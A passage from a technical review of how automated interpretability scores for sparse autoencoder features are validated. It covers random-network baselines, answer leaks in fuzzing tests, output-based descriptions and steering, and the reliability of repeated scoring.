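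Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The results were similar with detection scoring, and when Heap and colleagues changed the dictionary size or trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

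The automated score also depended little on the quality of the SAE. For the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs, with only twice as many features as numbers in the activation list and only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones but had similar automated scores.

With 100 features per SAE, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between trained and random networks, and only the smallest model was rerun with new random seeds. No people rated the features. Still, a researcher who saw only the largest model's scores would have had little chance of telling the trained network from the random one.

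### Why a random network has readable features

The network receives the same embedding each time the word "papers" occurs. Multiplying that embedding by a random matrix gives the same new vector every time, so an SAE can still learn a feature for "papers".

More generally, suppose an activation **x** is a sum of a few directions **d** with strengths *z*. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = W\sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i \,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

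The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, and most of them are still zero. Text already has this sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most places. A random network can pass on this structure without having learned anything about language.

Real networks also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through small random networks with such a step. SAEs could describe the outputs with few active features almost as well when the inputs were plain noise as when they had a sparse structure. Random networks may create sparsity as well as preserve it, and it is unclear which effect matters more in the Pythia experiments. The noise control suggests that sparsity isn't enough to make features readable. Each token must also have a consistent embedding, although that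 embedding can be random.

Heap and colleagues print nine features from the random versions of the largest model, and these fit this account. Each feature activates on a single word or piece of a word in its top passages: trainers, papers, Fest, lat, small, tasks, Pul, Stark and Christian.

The account also suggests that trained networks should do better than random ones where the interesting concepts aren't already visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. They suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the way a rare word is.

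### Counting the words behind a feature

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that helps to separate trained from random networks. Token entropy describes how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that splits its activation equally between "papers" and "documents" has an entropy of 1, and one that spreads it equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

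Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in this way. In the noise control, features activated on many unrelated tokens and entropy was high throughout, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning.

Entropy and the automated score are more informative together. In the random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, because the explainer couldn't find anything their tokens had in common. The trained network also had some features with high entropy and high scores, which activated on many different words even though the explainer could still identify what linked them.

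Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and say that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. A feature that activates on "car", "cars" and "Car" has a higher entropy than one that activates only on "car", but it is hardly more abstract. A feature that activates on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although the network must use context to identify that meaning.

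### The first comparison with a random network

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested a random network, which they made by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. This kept the individual weights but destroyed their arrangement. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores distinguished the trained model from the random one in that study. But in the study's appendix, the random network's features have a higher median automated score than the trained network's.

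The random network's features fell into two groups. Many activated only on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature", even when they activated weakly. The rest activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. The trained network also had single-token features, but they were fewer and less specific to their token. Among features that weren't tied to one token, the trained network's scored higher than the random network's, which scored about as well as ordinary neurons.

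The design of the test may have helped the random network. For each feature, a third of the sixty test examples showed its top tokens in other contexts. These examples are hard if a feature activates on "the" only in mathematical text, because the scorer must judge the context each time. If a feature activates on "nature" everywhere, the scorer only has to look for the word.

Human ratings favoured the trained network, but they covered a feature's effects on the model's output as well as what activates it. Of the 14 points on the annotator's scale, 3 depended on whether those effects were sensible. In a network with shuffled weights the effects are random, so even a perfectly clear feature could get at most 11 points, below the trained network's median of 12.

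In a separate test, Claude predicted from an explanation which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the random one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The evidence for this is the features not tied to a single token, the human ratings and the effects on output, since the overall automated score was evidence against it.

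### Readable but not learned

In the LessWrong forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one contributor accepts the results of Heap and colleagues as valid but attributes them partly to the automated scoring. The contributor points out that single-token features are the easiest kind to explain and that SAEs find them in random networks too. If a feature activates on "papers" and its explanation is "the word 'papers'", a person who reads the explanation can predict almost perfectly when the feature will activate. The score can therefore be an accurate measure of readability without showing that the network has learned or computed anything.

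Readability would be enough for a topic model, but people usually train an SAE to learn about the network. If the SAE would find the same feature in an untrained network, the feature is more informative about the text than about what the network does with it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for chance. That correction removes the salmon result, but it wouldn't remove Heap and colleagues' result, because the scores for random networks are far above chance and the features do follow words in the text. The mistake would be to treat a measurement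 of how predictable a feature is as evidence of what the network has learned.

Some of the random features also have explanations that would not help readers much. The explanation of the "Stark" feature describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The word is obvious from the top passages but hard to guess from the explanation alone. The explanation of the "lat" feature covers common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", which rules out very little.

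Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more. A high average could come from a dictionary full of single words or one full of abstract concepts, and a reader would have to look at the features or at another measure to tell which.

### Random parts inside the SAE

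In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder at random directions. In a "soft" version, they let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the encoder.

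GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE, then predicted which of 100 passages would activate each feature. Half of the passages did. For one common type of SAE, its predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 with the fully trained version and 0.88 with the soft version.

The soft version can still learn a great deal, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the score ignores what an SAE learns. With a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction at right angles to that starting point. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models tested, have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn which text should activate each feature, and the automated score tests only this.

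The baseline with the fixed encoder is more relevant, because the text that activates its features depends mostly on random numbers. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7. Scores were therefore lower when the SAE could not learn what its features respond to, although some features did well by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present all three baselines as a minimum that new types of SAE should beat, and as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs.

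### Rules that never read the explanation

A score can also be high because of how a researcher assembled the test. Chen examined fuzzing results stored by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features with their explanations and scores. The main sample covers 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Each run has twenty activating and five inactive passages, usually 17 tokens long.

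The passages below are invented but have the structure Chen describes. The feature is the one for return and reversal. Each word counts as a token, and the marked words are in bold.

| | Passage |
|---|---|
| Activating | After the storm the two ships had turned **back** toward the island to wait for better weather |
| Inactive | My **sister** bought frozen **pizzas** and some snacks for the party **that** our neighbours **held** on Friday |

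A scorer that uses the explanation accepts the first passage because "back" is about returning, and rejects the second because none of its marked words are about returning. But the software cuts each activating passage around the feature's strongest activation, so that activation usually falls on the ninth token. It marks inactive passages at fixed positions that almost never include the ninth. A scorer that answers 1 whenever the ninth token is marked also gets both passages right, whatever language they are in.

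Over the 1,001 runs, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The number of marks gives the answer away too, since inactive passages had 3.6 on average and activating ones 1.9. Chen found similar cues in other fuzzing data:

| Test data | What the rule checks | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Whether the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
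| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software | Whether the 25th of 32 tokens is unmarked | 0.978 | Not scored |

The Gemma row covers only 12 features. The SAEBench test isn't open to these rules, because its scorer sees no marks.

How well a rule can do depends on how differently the two kinds of passage are marked. Chen gives the limit as

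$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between activating and inactive passages in how often any set of mark patterns occurs. If the centre token is marked in 97% of activating passages and 1% of inactive ones, a rule that checks only this token gets ½(1 + 0.96), or 0.98. If both kinds of passage follow the same pattern of marks, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. A researcher could achieve this by copying the positions of the marks from activating passages to inactive ones, which Chen proposes but did not try. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2009 when they avoided rare words as intruders.

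Simulation scores can benefit from a different cue, which is whether a passage is one of the neuron's top passages or a random one. The files that Bills and colleagues published for GPT-2's neurons list each neuron's five top passages before the random ones. Chen tried a rule that predicts full activation on every token of the first five passages and none on the rest. The rule's average correlation across 400 neurons was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, even though it gives every token in a passage the same value. GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it can't have used the same rule, but the result shows how much this cue can contribute to a simulation score.

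### Whether scorers use the cues

Showing that a rule can score highly doesn't prove that the language models got their scores in the same way. The result for the centre-token rule is also uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software, inferring which version had run. If the marks in inactive passages had been placed at random, about a fifth of those passages would have had one on the centre token. The rule's accuracy would then have been 0.880, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it is safer evidence that the test leaks its answers.

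A test of whether a scorer follows the centre cue needs passages where the cue and the correct answer disagree. Chen found only 16 of these for each of three language models in a smaller set of 50 features. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages that had no mark in the centre and rejected all 5 inactive passages that had one, so they mostly ignored the cue and answered correctly. They were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well (a correlation of about 0.3), perhaps because they noticed the number of marks or because those features were clearer.

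The cues also seem to have mattered little in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test, where random explanations scored close to chance. A scorer that relied on the marks would have done much better. But the test used different passages from Neuronpedia's, and the cues may have differed too.

Scorers trained on such data are at greater risk. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using the stored passages and explanations of 360 features. On 100 new features, it reached a correlation of 0.526. The same kind of model trained without explanations reached 0.438, so most of the first model's correlation could be achieved without them. On text without the position cue, the first model's correlation fell to 0.193.

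### Giving the scorer the wrong explanation

Shuffling explanations among features directly tests whether a scorer uses them. If the score hardly changes, the explanations contributed little to it.

For this test, Chen cut passages of 64 tokens from ordinary web text so that a feature's strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. On 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it did better with the right explanation for 46 of the features. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the result doesn't depend on Jev. (These are correlations, so they can't be compared with the fuzzing accuracies above.)

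The scorers clearly used the explanations, but an explanation can easily beat a shuffled control. Even the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'" would score far higher than an explanation of an unrelated feature. The control can therefore show that an explanation is related to its feature, but not that it is precise.

Chen also tested whether the position cue changes which features score best. Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478) than on the ordinary text (0.331), but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The cue may therefore inflate scores without much affecting comparisons between features. This evidence is weak because the passages also differed in length and in the share of inactive ones, and the test covered only one scorer and one SAE. On artificial rankings, the same test detected a problem only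 once the cue made up about 60% of the score.

Chen, of Dimension Gate, declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev. TypeSafe AI does not disclose Jev's training data.

### Choosing a baseline

Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks, and Chen recommends reporting, next to every score, the result of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Both want readers to see how high the score would have been if the claim were false. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is impressive if the comparison score is 0.5, but readers learn little from it about the explanation if a rule that counts marks gets 0.97 on the same passages.

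The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that an explanation helps to predict a feature, a researcher needs to compare its score with those of shuffled explanations and simple rules. Features from the random networks in Heap and colleagues' study would probably pass this test, since a scorer could hardly pick out "papers" using an explanation about something else. A researcher who claims that training produced the feature therefore also needs a random network for comparison.

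*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using baselines with different degrees of randomness, such as a fully randomised network, a network with one randomised block, or a partly trained version. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, shows whether a feature could come from the embeddings alone. Even two fully random networks can give different baselines. SAE measurements from Pythia's starting weights were less like the trained model's than those from random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, possibly because training changes the size of the weights.

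The computation these baselines need is a poor reason to leave them out. A rule that counts marks needs almost none, and shuffled explanations at most double the amount of scoring. A random network needs more because it requires training a second SAE, but Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters in about twelve hours on a single graphics processor. A baseline for the average score needs only a sample of features, however large the dictionary is. Heap and colleagues, for example, used 100 per SAE.

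## Whether the explanation says what the feature does

Detection, fuzzing and simulation test whether an explanation predicts when a feature activates, but not whether it describes the feature's effect on the model. People often want to know that effect, especially if they plan to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature.

### The reputation feature

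Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, late in the network, that makes the model write words about reputation. Its input explanation had a detection score of 0.6, well below the median of 0.74 for features of this kind.

The feature activates where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but an explainer would have to predict text roughly as well as Gemma does to recognise such places. The feature's effect is much easier to describe, because a short list of the words it makes more probable is enough.

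Intervention scoring measures how well an explanation describes such effects. Paulo and colleagues take 40 passages that activate a feature and cut each one off at the first active token. For ten of them, the explainer sees which next tokens become more probable when the feature is strengthened, and summarises them in a few words, such as "numbers". For the other thirty, Gemma continues the text by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer reads both versions and calculates how probable the explanation is as a description of what each text has too much of. The score is

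$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{i}) - \log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{g})\right]$$

where **z** is the explanation, **i** is the text with the intervention, **g** is the text without it, and the average runs over the passages. If "reputation" has a log probability of −6 after the first text and −9 after the second, the difference is 3, so the intervention makes the explanation about 20 times more probable.

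A strong enough intervention would make Gemma repeat one word after every prompt, and almost any feature would then be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If two tokens start at 50% each and the intervention moves them to 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.22. A program adjusts the intervention for each feature until the average divergence is within 10% of a target.

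In layer 32, SAE features had higher intervention scores than random features, and correct explanations had higher scores than shuffled ones. Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with hard-to-explain inputs tended to have effects that were a little easier to explain. This suggests that fuzzing scores don't help find features with explainable effects. But because the two scores came from different explanations, one of the inputs and one of the effects, the correlation doesn't show whether an input explanation can predict an effect. Paulo and colleagues also left intervention scores out of their comparison with human grades.

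### One description, two tests

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested the same descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. One feature they studied activates on text about business and competition, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. Only together do the inputs and the effect suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

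The descriptions were based on three kinds of data. The first, and the usual one, is text that activates the feature. The second is a list of tokens obtained by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The third is a list of the tokens whose scores changed most when the feature was strengthened on 32 random passages.

In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of text, one written with this feature strengthened and two with other features strengthened, and tried to pick the set that matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage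 of descriptions that passed for one group of SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error of about 3 points.

| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Tokens from the feature's direction | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Tokens whose scores changed | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| All three kinds of data together | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| The three descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 |

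Here the output-centred descriptions did far worse on inputs and at best slightly better on effects. Their advantage on effects was clearer for one group of features from Gemma 2 2B (56.5% and 54.9%, against 49.2% for activating text) but disappeared for a group from GPT-2 small. Combining the sources usually helped. The input test is lenient, because unrelated sentences rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

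Six graduate students rated how well descriptions of 100 features fitted the features' inputs and effects. Their ratings followed the same order. Descriptions based on activating text did better on inputs, those based on tokens from the feature's direction did better on effects, and those that combined the two did best on both. The lead on effects was smaller than expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice a subtle change across many texts. On inputs, descriptions based on activating text may have had an unfair advantage, because the students compared them with the same data the explainer had used.

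Output-centred descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for features that had seemed dead, and activated 62% of those from one type of SAE but 9% from another. These descriptions work poorly for features that no word expresses, such as one that tracks a token's position.

### Scores and steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for features that steer well. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours, then calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much a token from the list is promoted when the feature is strengthened.

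A feature for "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. (The input score isn't an interpretability score, since a feature can score 0 and still activate on text that is easy to describe.)

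Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times better than in an earlier study. Compared with their own unfiltered results, steering was about 1.9 times better in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and 1.2 times better in another. *From Input to Output* later tested the filter on Gemma 2 2B, and its figures imply that steering was slightly worse with the filter than without it.

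In October 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared SAEBench interpretability scores with steering scores for 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. A judge model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

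The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of SAE pairs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with more than 500 active features per token.

The study then kept only features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% on average compared with selecting features by output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. But this second correlation uses each SAE's gain from the selection, and an SAE that already steered well had less to gain. Both correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they can't show whether the better-explained features within one SAE are better for steering.

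### Why activations can't settle it

Researchers often choose which features to steer based on how closely the features' activations follow some behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the top-ranked features on such measures was not the best choice for several steering methods and tasks. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why.

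Suppose two features are always active together and equally strongly, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first correlates perfectly with the output, yet removing it doesn't change the output. Ordinary text isn't enough to show this, because it never activates one feature without the other. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can agree on all the activations a body of text produces and still respond differently when an intervention sets the activations to values the text never produces.

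Anyone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients. For a small intervention, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where *H* is the activations, Δ(*H*) is the change that the intervention makes to them, and ∇*F*(*H*) is how sensitive the output *F* is to each activation. If an intervention lowers one activation by 2 and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of that activation, the predicted effect is −0.2.

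In 91% to 97% of cases across four language models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from correlations were right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing partly because the method predicted no change for any feature that was inactive on the last token, and those predictions counted as wrong. Gradients became unreliable for very strong interventions.

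Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. They studied statistical rankings, not written explanations, but automated interpretability scores also depend only on text and activations, so their argument also applies to those scores.

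### Coffee, coffins and robins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They succeeded with their first example, a feature explained as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

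Other features behaved less predictably:

- A feature explained as "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead.
- Strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Only at double the strength did it become tennis.
- Strengthening a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger settings gave the same answer.

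In the coffin example, the feature's inputs and effects agree with each other, and the explanation is wrong about both. A test that included "coffin" would have revealed the error without any steering. The robin is a better example of an effect that the explanation doesn't predict. The switch to soccer may be an accident, because the model's output is partly random and the example shows only one continuation at each strength.

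Ronge and colleagues say their examples aren't representative and so can't show how often explanations fail. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use features for safety. They recommend studying how features affect the output before asking what those features represent, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without fully knowing how it works.

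### An agent that explains both ends

*From Input to Output*, from September 2026, describes DAFI, an AI agent that explains what activates each feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI tests each part of the explanation and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds. Its input test uses passages that fall just outside the explanation, which makes it stricter than a test with unrelated sentences. For 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, the share passing all three tests rose from 8% to 80%.

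Among the 215 features whose input and output explanations both passed, 29.3% had the same meaning in input and output. One of these activates on building materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". Another 63.7% had different but related meanings. For example, one activates on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. The remaining 7% had no clear connection between the two meanings. One of these activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

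The headline figure of 70.7% of features differing in meaning depends on how one distinguishes the same meaning from a related one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged 41% of the descriptions they compared to be similar. A reader who knew only that a feature responds to tourism would not be surprised to see it promote "Malibu".

The two researchers who rated 40 features for this study judged the third explanation. They scored the plausibility of the connection from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, and didn't see DAFI's scores or each other's. DAFI's automatic score matched one researcher's pass or fail result for 38 features (95%) and the other's for 37 (92.5%). The researchers also agreed with each other on 92.5%. With 40 features, the 95% confidence interval for 92.5% agreement is about 80% to 97%. The check supports using the automatic score to judge whether a connection is plausible,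 but it didn't test whether someone who read the explanation could predict what the feature would do in a new text.

### When an input description is enough

A description of what activates a feature can be correct and useful even if it doesn't predict the feature's effects. Someone who uses features to search medical documents only needs to know when those features activate. Guo and colleagues consider activation statistics useful for finding candidate features, as long as other evidence supports any claim about an intervention.

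A failed steering test doesn't show that an input description is wrong either. When Arad and colleagues strengthened the "primary" feature, the model repeated "school". They treat this as a failure because the text became repetitive instead of changing in a meaningful way. But a reader who knew that the feature detects the word "primary" could have predicted "school", and the result suggests that later layers use the feature as a sign that the previous word was "primary".

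Other claims need evidence about the output:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The feature is active when text mentions coffee | Activations on text with and without coffee |
| Strengthening it makes the model write about coffee | Text written with the feature at several strengths |
| The model uses it to answer questions about coffee | Changes in the answers when the feature is removed or swapped |
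| It represents the concept of coffee | Activations and effects |

The last row follows a definition that Ronge and colleagues adopt. Under this definition, part of a network represents a concept only if that part is active when the concept is present and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Huang and colleagues tested a claim of the third kind in their swapping experiment, and GPT-4's explanations of neurons mostly failed the test.

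To test whether an explanation helps people understand a feature's effects, researchers would have to ask people to predict those effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues came close to this when they gave three graduate students their output test for 100 features. The judge model outperformed the students, so its pass rates may overstate how well a person could use the same descriptions.

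## Choosing and training by the score

Researchers also use interpretability scores to choose between types of SAE, to pick the best of several explanations and to train explainers. Whenever they keep the highest-scoring option, they risk keeping one that scored well by luck or because of a flaw in the test. The risk from luck is greater when the scores are less repeatable.

### Scoring the same features again

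In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one, and measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. They varied the corpus (one of two general text collections, Wikipedia or computer code), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases). For each feature, they also made five random draws of ten passages from the hundred that activated it most.

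Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much the features differ in score, and the second measures how much a single feature's score changes between repetitions. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which counts as good. An ICC below 0.5 counts as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a feature's own scores vary as much as scores from different features. The table gives the results for Pythia.

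| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected simulation and detection scores, as it should, but drawing new passages changed the scores of individual features almost completely. One Pythia feature got the explanation "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws. Its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, so a researcher who checked only that the explanation stayed the same would have missed the problem.

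A low ICC across corpora is less worrying, because a feature can have different uses in different kinds of text. For another Pythia feature, the explanation from general text was about infectious diseases and the one from code was about computer viruses, and both scored well. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the two corpora of general text.

They also checked whether the same features score highest each time. The Jaccard index of two top-ten lists is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Lift is this index divided by the value expected by chance. With 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation on Pythia, the lift between draws was 0.82, so the ten best features in one draw were no more likely than any others to be among the ten best in the next. Fuzzing did better, with a lift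 of 6.19, but that still means the lists shared only two or three features out of ten.

In the study, the draw accounts for far more of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores than the type of SAE does. The shares are 59% and less than 7% in the main text, but 50% and 2% in the full table.

### How much of this is chance

Some of the variation between draws doesn't look random. If the draws were independent for each feature, the average over 150 or more features should hardly change from one draw to the next. But Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and Apertus's were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Both models scored highest on the third draw and lowest on the fifth, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a random seed that picked passages at the same ranks for every feature.

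A shift that affects all features equally lowers the ICC but leaves their order unchanged, so it may explain part of the low ICC for simulation, but not why the top ten changed. Such a shift would barely affect a comparison of several SAEs on one draw. But it could invalidate a comparison between two papers, since the averages for three types of SAE on Pythia ranged only from 0.60 to 0.76.

The tests were also small. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive passages, so a score could change only in steps of 0.05. Within a draw, the features' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06, which made the features difficult to rank reliably. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, which should reduce chance errors by about two thirds. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, close to guessing and far below Paulo and colleagues' median of 0.76. The poor reliability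 of fuzzing may therefore be specific to this version of the task.

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer of each model and always used Gemini Flash as the scorer. They tested only reliability, without human participants. Their review of earlier SAE papers doesn't count how many used human judges, so it can't be compared on this point with Hoyle and colleagues' review of forty topic-model papers, none of which included a systematic human evaluation.

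### When the score becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One reason is that a feature chosen for its high score may have scored high partly by luck. Suppose the average feature scores 0.6 and a researcher keeps one that scored 0.9. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.2, that feature's expected score on a new draw is only 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.66. Luck is likely to add more to the winning score when the researcher chooses from more candidates.

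Testing an explanation on new passages shows whether its high score was luck, but it doesn't reveal flaws that the new test shares with the old one. For example, the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'" would get the highest score again on nearly every new set of random passages. Someone who searches for high scores will tend to find explanations that exploit such a flaw, without intending to.

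Researchers who choose a type of SAE by its average score are fairly well protected from random error, since most errors in single features cancel out over a large sample, but their choice still depends on which score they use. On Pythia, the standard SAE had a higher average than the Matryoshka SAE for simulation (0.76 against 0.60) but a slightly lower one for detection (0.66 against 0.68). There is little evidence that people would notice the difference, given that raters found JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable. A model chosen for its higher score may be no clearer to people, as happened with the clear winner on NPMI among Hoyle and colleagues' topic models.

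### Tuning a direction until it is easy to explain

Bills and colleagues raised the score by changing what was being explained rather than the explanation. They started with random directions, each a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 explained each direction and simulated its activations, and they then adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones. After several rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer.

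The high score doesn't show that GPT-2 uses these directions for anything. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and with that many adjustable weights it is possible to match a wide range of sentences. Even combinations of 16 random neurons did fairly well in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The score could still mean that the layer contains many clear concepts that are hard to see in single neurons, which is also the reason for using SAEs.

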